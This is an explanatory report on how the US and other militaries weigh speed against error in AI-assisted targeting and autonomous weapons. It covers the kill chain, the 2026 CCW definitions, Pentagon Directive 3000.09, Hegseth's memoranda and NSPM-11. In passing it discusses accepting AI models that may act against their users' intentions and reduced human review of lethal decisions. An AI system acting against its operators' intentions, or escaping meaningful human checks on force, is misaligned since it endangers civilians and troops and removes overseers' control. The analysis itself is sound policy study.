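# How militaries differ in the risk they accept when machines set the pace, and what this means for escalation

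## What it means for machines to set the pace and for a military to accept the risk

Armed forces now use software at nearly every stage of an attack. It sorts radar returns and video, marks objects that look like enemy vehicles or launchers, ranks them, matches each to a weapon, and in some systems fires it. In most cases a person still gives the order, but increasingly works at the software's pace. A machine-led tempo is a pace of operations that depends on how fast software detects, recommends or acts, with people adjusting to it.

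A force that lets machines set the pace gains time but checks less, so it misses mistakes that a slower procedure would have caught. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and the European allies all face this trade-off, but they differ in how much error they accept for the sake of speed, who has the authority to accept it, and who answers for it afterwards.

### One incoming drone, step by step

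In its simplest form, the targeting cycle is that a force detects something, identifies it, decides what to do, strikes, and assesses the result. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), has six steps for targets that turn up during an operation: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, an extract from a commercial military handbook, applies it to hostile drones.

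If a radar detects a small drone three kilometres from a supply base, flying towards it at 100 kilometres an hour, the drone will arrive in 108 seconds.

Software replaces people most completely in detection. No sentry can watch the whole sky, so a program filters the signals from radars, cameras and microphones and raises an alarm. Small drones that fly low are hard to pick out. According to The Lightning Press, short-range ones also often take off well inside the area the sensors cover, which shortens the warning.

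Next, an operator or software must identify the object, which may be an enemy drone, one of the base's own, or a hobbyist's. Private drones make this step especially difficult in peacetime. Software can compare the object's shape, speed and radio signal with stored examples and suggest a label, while an operator looks at the camera picture if there is time. A wrong label carries over into every later step. Meanwhile, the system tracks the drone, ranks it against other threats and assigns a weapon to use against it.

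An officer then confirms the identification, checks that the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) permit an attack, and approves it. If identification has taken 40 seconds and the gun needs 20 to aim and fire, 48 seconds remain for this decision. If ten drones arrive together and one officer must approve each shot, the officer has under five seconds for each. This is the review time, meaning the time a person has to check one machine recommendation before the force acts on it. Software that speeds up detection can shorten the review time by producing more recommendations, even if a person must still approve each one.

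Machines largely carry out the strike itself, because a person cannot reliably aim a gun by hand at a small, weaving aircraft. Afterwards the crew assesses whether the drone is down, whether to fire again, or whether to warn the places it was heading for. Software can do this too, but if it relies on the same sensor that mislabelled the object, it may report a success and no one may ever discover the mistake.

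Few people object to automation at the two ends of this sequence, or even in the middle when the threat is fast enough. Militaries already accept some autonomy where events move too fast for people to react, as in missile interception, according to European Security & Defence's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). The dispute is over the decision to kill. People reviewing that decision have little time and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. People can also trust machines too little. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) found evidence of both problems in earlier research. An operator who has seen many false alarms, for example, may ignore a real one and let a drone through.

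### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. In the example above, a gun that fires on its own at whatever the software labels hostile is an autonomous weapon. If the same software instead shows its output on a screen to an officer who decides whether to fire, it is decision support.

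With a human in the loop, the force attacks nothing until a person approves, while with a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. Neither term specifies how long the person has to decide, so the terms alone don't show which arrangement is safer, though many people think of the first as safe and the second as risky. For example, five seconds to approve an attack may allow less thought than five minutes to veto one.

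States have argued over these definitions for more than a decade. The most common starting point is the US Department of Defense's definition from 2012. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* recounts that it defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that this definition includes mundane equipment that armies have owned for decades. Anyone who wants to ban or limit autonomous weapons therefore has to explain what happens to the missile defences that already protect ships and cities.

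The main international forum for this argument is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which a Group of Governmental Experts has met for years. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed a working characterisation, almost every word of which had been in dispute. It covers weapons and technological components operating together that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, and without intervention by a human operating the system. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, examines the text in detail.

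Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that New Zealand, Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and others thought the word "lethal" unnecessary, because the law of war does not sort weapons by whether they kill, and because an autonomous weapon can also wound people or destroy objects. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) warns that a state could use the word "identifying" to narrow the category. A government might argue, for instance, that a weapon that strikes whatever trips its sensor identifies nothing and so falls outside it.

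The words "capable of" make the test what a system can do, whatever purpose its designers had in mind, as the chair recorded in a United Nations transcript of the September session. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and not adopted them. A gun with an automatic mode would seem to qualify even if its crew always fires by hand. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated combination" of weapon and components, which would have excluded, for example, a weather station whose data a missile battery can do without. The agreed wording drops that condition. Sari sees a further difficulty in networks where one sensor spots the target, another confirms it and a third machine fires, because the parts that make up the "weapon" may change from one hour to the next.

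Another question is how precisely a person must have chosen the target. The chair distinguished a group that the attackers have picked out, such as one particular formation, from a category within which the machine finds its own targets. A system that finds its own targets within a category is still an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) shows how this distinction can quickly blur. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm hunts for them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander or the software chose those targets.

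The debate mostly leaves out decision-support systems. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted that an earlier version of the characterisation would not cover AI tools that inform targeting decisions, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. This gap is awkward because a recommendation that a person reviews for only a few seconds can produce much the same result as an autonomous strike.

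Governments that own or plan weapons a future rule might cover have an interest in how those weapons are defined. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tan reports that American diplomats in 2016 described this phrase as deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, while Austria warned against having many national interpretations. In the September session, Türkiye put on record that references to control do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Translating terms takes work even when both sides act in good faith. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue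 decided to write parallel glossaries so that each side would know what the other meant.

### Accepting risk, and whose risk it is

"Risk absorption" here means the amount and kind of error a military is prepared to accept, and to live with afterwards, in order to let machines act sooner or more freely. It is not an established term in military doctrine, but three more familiar terms cover parts of it. Risk tolerance is the level of risk an organisation is willing to run, usually fixed in advance. Risk acceptance is a particular official's decision to go ahead, knowing what could go wrong. Operational risk, in military use, is the danger to a mission and to the troops carrying it out. Banks use the same phrase for losses from failed procedures, people or systems, which is closer to a software error. None of these terms covers how a military responds after an error. An army that announces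 a low tolerance for mistakes, but carries on exactly as before when they happen, has high risk absorption.

It also matters which failures a military tolerates. Konaev and colleagues wanted more tolerance for technical failure in research, where many projects fail, but in the same passage warned against rushing immature systems to troops who do not understand how they fail. A failed prototype costs money, while the same fault in the field can kill people, who may not belong to the military that accepted the risk.

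A commander who lets software act faster is trading four risks against each other.

At a base under drone attack, the most obvious risk is harm to the force's own people. Automatic fire protects the crew when a person would decide too late, but it can also hit friendly forces, as American Patriot missile batteries did in 2003.

Harm to civilians depends heavily on what the machine may attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted states to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying passengers. A weapon that still listed the bus as a target would hit the passengers.

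Of all the risks, the people closest to the trigger are least able to judge the risk of a wider war. The officer at the base sees a drone, but a government may later have to deal with whoever sent it.

Finally, a force can lose because it acted too slowly, either in the seconds of an engagement or over the months or years it takes to field a weapon. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," the American defence secretary Pete Hegseth said in a September 2026 speech, reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo he issued that November about the longer delay, which is meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

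Better identification can reduce more than one of these risks at once, protecting both the crew and a passing airliner. But when only review time is left to cut, reducing one risk usually raises another, often for different people.

### Three ways a conflict can grow

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when one side knows the other will see an action as escalation and takes it anyway. For example, a state that is losing on the ground might start bombing its opponent's power stations to force a settlement.

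Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that takes it does not expect the other to see it as escalation. HCSS's *Preventing the Unthinkable* (2022), a Dutch think-tank study of Russia and the West, includes a scenario in which one side strikes a command system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may mean only to slow the enemy's tanks, but the enemy may see the strike as an attempt to disarm its nuclear missiles. Konaev and colleagues describe a case closer to machine autonomy, in which uncrewed boats are used for deception in the South China Sea. This is technically possible and could be destabilising in such crowded waters.

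Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken attack. Examples include another HCSS scenario, in which Russian forces hit NATO assets by accident, and a drone that navigates off course and strikes across a border.

HCSS also considers a Russian attack based on faulty intelligence, which is harder to classify. The leaders order the attack on purpose and can foresee the reaction, but they would not have ordered it had they known the truth, so it is deliberate escalation based on a mistake. Software that only advises can contribute to such an attack without controlling a weapon, which is one reason to study decision-support systems alongside autonomous ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) argues that incidents can escalate a crisis but that truly inadvertent wars are rare.

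### What outsiders can observe

No military publishes the number of errors it will put up with. Its habits have to be read from four signs.

- What may soldiers delegate to a machine? Limits can apply to the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, all of which the experts' 2025 rolling text lists. Permission to shoot down drones over one's own base is a much smaller grant than permission to hunt vehicles across a province.
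- Who can approve an exception or waive a check? In the United States, under both the 2012 and 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", as the trade publication Breaking Defense reported. A waiver that needs a deputy secretary is rarer than one a battalion commander can grant.
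- How much testing and review time do the rules require? This includes trials in realistic conditions before a weapon enters service, and the seconds or minutes a person has for each recommendation once it is in use.
- What happens after an error? A military may investigate, punish someone, retrain the crew, change the software, pay compensation, or do nothing. Accountability requires that others can identify who decided, have that person or institution explain the decision, and impose consequences.

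The evidence for these signs is uneven. Written policy shows what a government has committed itself to and what an officer could get into trouble for, but even insiders misread it. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the American directive recalled in War on the Rocks that campaigners took the 2012 version as a sign of secret stockpiles of killer robots, while many inside the department believed it banned autonomous weapons. Written policy also doesn't show how often officials apply it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers.

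Battlefield practice is better evidence of what a force tolerates, though the public usually learns of it from a single unit, a single wreck or one set of anonymous interviews. Differing definitions make this evidence harder to interpret. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported experts' view that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. That is hard to reconcile with the broad American definition, which already covers decades-old equipment, unless "fully autonomous" means something narrower.

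Propaganda and sales claims need the most discounting. An army at war has reason to exaggerate its machines' abilities to the enemy and its own restraint to everyone else. Scale AI's talk of "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and execute actions in several steps, shows what the firm wants to sell but is weak evidence of what any brigade does. Russia has assured other governments that autonomous weapons can reduce harm under the law of war. This establishes its negotiating position, but only records of actual strikes can show whether Russian drones spare civilian cars.

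## United States: a policy that treats delay as the greater risk

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and people have spent most of the time since arguing over whether it bans such weapons. The bigger changes in 2026 were outside the directive. President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to adopt AI much faster, and some of the officials who must check new weapons now must also remove whatever delays those weapons.

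### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a Department of Defense directive, covers the design, testing, purchase and use of weapons with autonomous functions. It does not cover cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012, and the department issued the latest public version in January 2023.

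Its central rule is that the people who command and operate these weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The text deliberately leaves the level undefined. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this judgment covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require a person to control the weapon manually. A commander who studies a stretch of sea, confirms that no civilian ships are there and then releases a weapon to hunt warships in that area for six hours could well have exercised such judgment.

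The testing duties are more specific. The service that develops a weapon must check its hardware and software, then test it in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. The weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Operators need a display they can understand and a clear way to switch functions on and off. After the first operational trials, testers must examine later software changes to make sure the safety features still work.

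The directive's glossary comes closest to stating how much error is tolerable. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, including more collateral damage than the law and their orders allow. Under the glossary's definition, weapons need not achieve the lowest possible risk, because they could do so only by never attacking anything. The definition openly accepts some risk but gives no figure. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so any figures would be in technical standards or programme documents.

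### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need the agreement of three senior officials in addition to going through the ordinary procurement system. The officials decide once before formal development begins and again before the weapon reaches troops. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A working group with members from the department's legal, testing, AI and planning offices advises them.

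At the development stage, the three must confirm, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and has passed a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they also need evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended.

Applied to some simple cases, the rules on who needs this review work out as follows.

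| Weapon | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A gun that fires by itself at drones attacking a staffed base, while an operator can stop it | No | It defends the base against objects, under supervision |
| The same gun, set to fire by itself at people | Yes | The exemption for base defence covers objects only |
| A missile that homes in on a tank an operator has chosen | No | The operator selected the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous |
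| A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model | Yes | A model of tank is a category, and the machine picks the target within it |
| A device that jams hostile drones by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

The exemption for base defence covers attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle one by one. Similar exemptions cover the defence of crewed ships and vehicles, and of uncrewed ones on deployment. A commander may not use an exempt gun for another purpose without specific approval. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so substantially that the old approval no longer fits. Whoever judges what is substantial therefore has considerable discretion, particularly over software that changes every few weeks.

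Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for the urgent-need waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver removes the senior review and its checklist, but the testing duties and the legal review that each service must conduct still apply because they are set out in other sections of the directive.

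### No ban, and no rule that a person approves each attack

The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Contrary to a number of news reports, the Congressional Research Service says the directive does not ban these weapons. The senior review exists to approve them, so it would have little purpose if they were banned.

Even officers have misread the policy. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that it required a person to authorise each engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called him "simply wrong". The 2023 rewrite of the policy was meant to clear up such misreadings. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the rewrite,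 told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that it was "not a major policy change".

The Pentagon says little about how strict the review is in practice. When DefenseScoop asked about it, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

Pentagon officials sometimes describe their practice in stricter terms than the directive. In June 2026 one told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The same report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, revealed that the Joint Staff had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The public still has only the 2018 edition. A new chapter on the future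 of targeting foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move humans from in the loop to on the loop, and says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for whatever a tool recommends. The chapter does not order the fielding of any system, but it shows that the Joint Staff regards the present arrangement as temporary.

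Another gap matters more for current operations. The directive covers only weapon systems, so software that recommends targets to a person seems to fall outside it, even at the scale of the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the Iran war. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should widen its definitions to treat the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

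### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior leaders a six-page AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War (2026). The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and describes military AI as a race. In its most quoted sentence, Hegseth asks readers to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

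Hegseth doesn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it, and in that sense he was accepting models that sometimes act against their users' intentions. But the sentence comes in a passage about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may partly have meant agreement among offices. Either way, he decided in advance that delay was the greater risk for every project, whereas the directive has officials weigh the consequences of failure for each weapon.

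The memorandum requires the department's chief digital and AI officer to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. Thirty days may be plenty for an office assistant that drafts emails. But if a model is part of a weapon, the directive's rule on retesting software changes also applies, so testers would have to repeat their work at roughly the pace of commercial releases. Automated tests might make this manageable, but testers might also come under pressure to decide that a new model differs little from the last one.

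A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting and the permissions that software needs to run on military networks. He wanted officials to weigh risks against each other "as if we were at war".

The under secretary for research and engineering sets up this board and is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development under Directive 3000.09. The same person now has to scrutinise certain weapons and remove obstacles to fielding AI. The directive is department policy rather than statute, and the memorandum does not exempt it from the board's powers, though nothing public shows that the board has waived any part of it.

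The department's choice of measures may matter even more. The AI office must report each month on "deployment velocity" and operational cycle time for seven leading projects. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons in hours. The reports go to the deputy secretary, who also grants waivers from the weapons review. Hegseth also asked for measures of how much people use each system and how it affects missions, and future funding will depend mainly on these. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The memorandum sets no corresponding measure for wrong identifications, near misses or overruled recommendations. A programme manager reading it would quickly learn that delay can damage a career, but would learn much less about how many mistakes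 are acceptable.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

Commercial AI models usually come with conditions of use. Hegseth wanted models without any that might limit lawful military use, and he gave the acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

This brought the department into conflict with Anthropic, which supplied AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks. According to NDTV, Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Tan links the dispute, which began in February 2026, to the unsettled definitions in Directive 3000.09. Since the directive allows autonomous weapons that pass review, "any lawful use" covers more than the Pentagon says it does today. Anthropic's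 condition would have been stricter than the government's own rule.

The two sides were arguing about who had the right to accept the risk. A government can reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful missions its software will support, particularly once troops depend on it. But the supplier may know better than its customer how often the model fails, and if the contract permits every lawful use, the supplier can act on that knowledge only by declining the contract.

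The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions lasting at most a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The memorandum's wording is somewhat looser, since it refers to a pattern of conduct and does not mention usage policies by name.

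### The order to revise the directive

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year after that. CSIS notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. NSPM-11 replaced a Biden administration national security memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

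That is a fair summary of the memorandum's emphasis, but it understates how much of the text concerns reliability. Agencies must ensure that AI systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. Commanders remain accountable. For autonomous weapons, the memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" that respects the chain of command. The memorandum does not specify whether the revised directive should shorten the review, widen the exemptions or change the phrase about human judgment.

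A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth with objections, mostly about the danger to American forces and alliances (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). Gallego feared that weaker safeguards would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could exploit this by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego thought 90 days was too short for him to be confident that anyone had analysed these risks.

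The senator put six questions to Hegseth, with answers due by 26 June. They included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from the recommendations of decision-support systems; whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory; and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff working on civilian harm. The question about allies raises a problem for any policy that treats delay as the only threat to military power, because a force that loses the use of an ally's airfield after one bad strike may lose far more time than it saved by skipping a test.

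The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. As of early December, there was no public text of a revised directive, nor any public report that the Pentagon had issued one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, as the Joint Staff did with its targeting doctrine. The 2023 version remains the latest that outsiders can read.

### Counter-drone weapons and the cost of saying no

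On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that applies the same thinking in much more detail. Unauthorised drones had been flying over American bases, reportedly sometimes in coordinated swarms. The automatic gun in the table above needs no senior review under Directive 3000.09, but it still needs safety and legal reviews, and its crew needs permission to use radio frequencies and connect to networks. Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026) reports that officials handling such requests must now treat delay as an operational risk.

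ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the procedure. Every approval hurdle must have a named owner, a deadline and a route to higher authority. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's work against drones. If no answer comes within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take about 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a change creates a new risk. Where testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the paperwork continues.

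Much of this is sensible administration, because two services that want the same jammer for the same purpose gain little from testing its safety twice. According to the department's own release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons, authorise violations of law, or allow compromises to public safety.

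The procedure makes it harder for an official to refuse than to approve. An official who refuses must explain why in writing to the task force whose mission is to get the equipment into use, and the published accounts describe no similar duty for approvals. Vincent reported that in a corrected version of the memorandum dated 5 November, Hegseth had officials record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction also removed a deputy general counsel who was to coordinate legal support. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, so the task force is involved in both the push for speed and the paperwork that checks it.

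Counting delay as a risk corrects an imbalance. An official who wrongly approves a weapon may face an inquiry, while one who delayed a request for six months used to face no consequences, even if a drone hit the base in the meantime. But the new system may reverse the incentive. An engineer who is unsure whether a jammer will disturb civilian aircraft now has a reason to call the risk "manageable".

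### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

West and Strasiser's plan depends heavily on learning from use. In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military expands and which it cuts. Companies would work directly with military units, and combatant commanders, who run operations in a region such as the Pacific, could choose their own mix of machines. West and Strasiser promised that no system would be "declared ready on paper". This is a good remedy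 for procurement that produces well-documented weapons nobody wants. But using combat as a test means accepting that some faults will be found there, where they may harm other people. In the passages MeriTalk quotes, they promise to test whether commanders can fight with a machine. The new command would need a separate way to find out whom the machine hit by mistake.

The Autonomous Warfare Command has a tight timetable. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November set deadlines of 4 December for guidance to the forces, 31 December for talks with Congress about the powers the command wants, and 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander. The command should reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027.

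Accounts differ on how much of this needs legislation. Vincent writes that a new unified combatant command requires statutory authorisation. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) argues that the president can establish it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but that its intended powers over budgets and purchasing may need further action from Congress. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December that support in the annual defence bill was doubtful. West and Strasiser's memorandum notes that if legislation does not come, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

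### What Congress requires

Congress has demanded information about autonomous weapons in three successive defence acts but has not set a limit on the weapons themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, describing the change and explaining the reasons for it. If Hegseth has issued the revision that Trump ordered, those committees should know about it even though the public does not. The act for 2025 added a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, required until the end of 2029.

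*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA) requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver under the directive "or any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't avoid this duty by replacing the directive. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex. The yearly report must now also cover legal reviews.

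These are duties to tell Congress afterwards. A weapon could be in use for a month before the committees learn that no senior official reviewed it, and they would then have to pass a law or cut funding to stop it. If the Barrier Removal Board waived a testing rule under its own powers, the Pentagon might also argue that the waiver was not "under" Directive 3000.09 and that it did not have to notify Congress.

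Some senators want to go further. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but they bind nobody until both chambers pass the measure and it becomes law.

### Whether delay costs more than error

The administration argues that caution can also cause casualties. In NSPM-11 Trump wrote that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded AI and autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum also presents AI as a way to protect troops and make strikes precise enough to harm fewer civilians, a claim the American government had already made in a 2018 paper. The task force's spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, told Vincent that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving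 threat". Washington has also resisted binding international rules. In Geneva in November it proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026).

This argument is persuasive for a base under drone attack, because the threat exists, the target is an object, and a jammer protects nobody until it is used. It is weaker for a headquarters choosing buildings to bomb next week, where an extra hour of checking may do no harm and a mistake can kill a family. The January memorandum does not distinguish between these cases, and applies the same ranking of risks to a drone swarm, a targeting assistant and a program for office work.

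Critics doubt that the safeguards will hold under pressure for speed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reported concern at a hearing in Washington on 16 September that AI targeting could move faster than people can verify it.

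The best available evidence on this comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. For its report of 14 October 2026, described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the office surveyed ten officials, each working on a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

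Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. Some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps towards the principles. The principles come from a 2021 memorandum that the department encourages people to follow but has not made a formal instruction. For weapons, however, Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring after fielding, so "don't know" would be a worrying answer from a team building one. Officials told the auditors that they wanted more expert help. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

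## China: faster command under central Party control

China's military newspaper has told officers for years that software may advise but a human commander must decide. This official position is nearly the opposite of what Trump described when he accused China and other, weaker competitors of neglecting human oversight. It is much harder to establish what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) does in practice, because it publishes theory, debates and requests to suppliers but almost nothing about systems in use.

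### What "intelligentized" warfare means

Chinese planners divide military modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanisation supplies modern ships, vehicles and aircraft, informatisation connects them through networks and data, and intelligentisation adds AI and related technologies. Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, told the PLA in 2017 to speed up the third phase, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

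An article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, traces the first official use of "intelligentized warfare" to China's 2019 defence white paper. The term had become doctrine a year later. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) argues that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a text from China's National Defense University, made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future war.

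Yet no law or white paper defines it. Toyo Keizai treats one definition as representative, that of Senior Colonel Li Minghai, a professor at the same university. Li describes a combined war on land, at sea, in air and space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and "cognitive" domains ("cognitive" refers to what people perceive and believe). In his description, forces fight this war with intelligent weapons and matching tactics over a network of connected devices. That would cover both a map display that suggests a route and a drone that chooses its own targets, so readers can't tell from the term how much a machine may decide.

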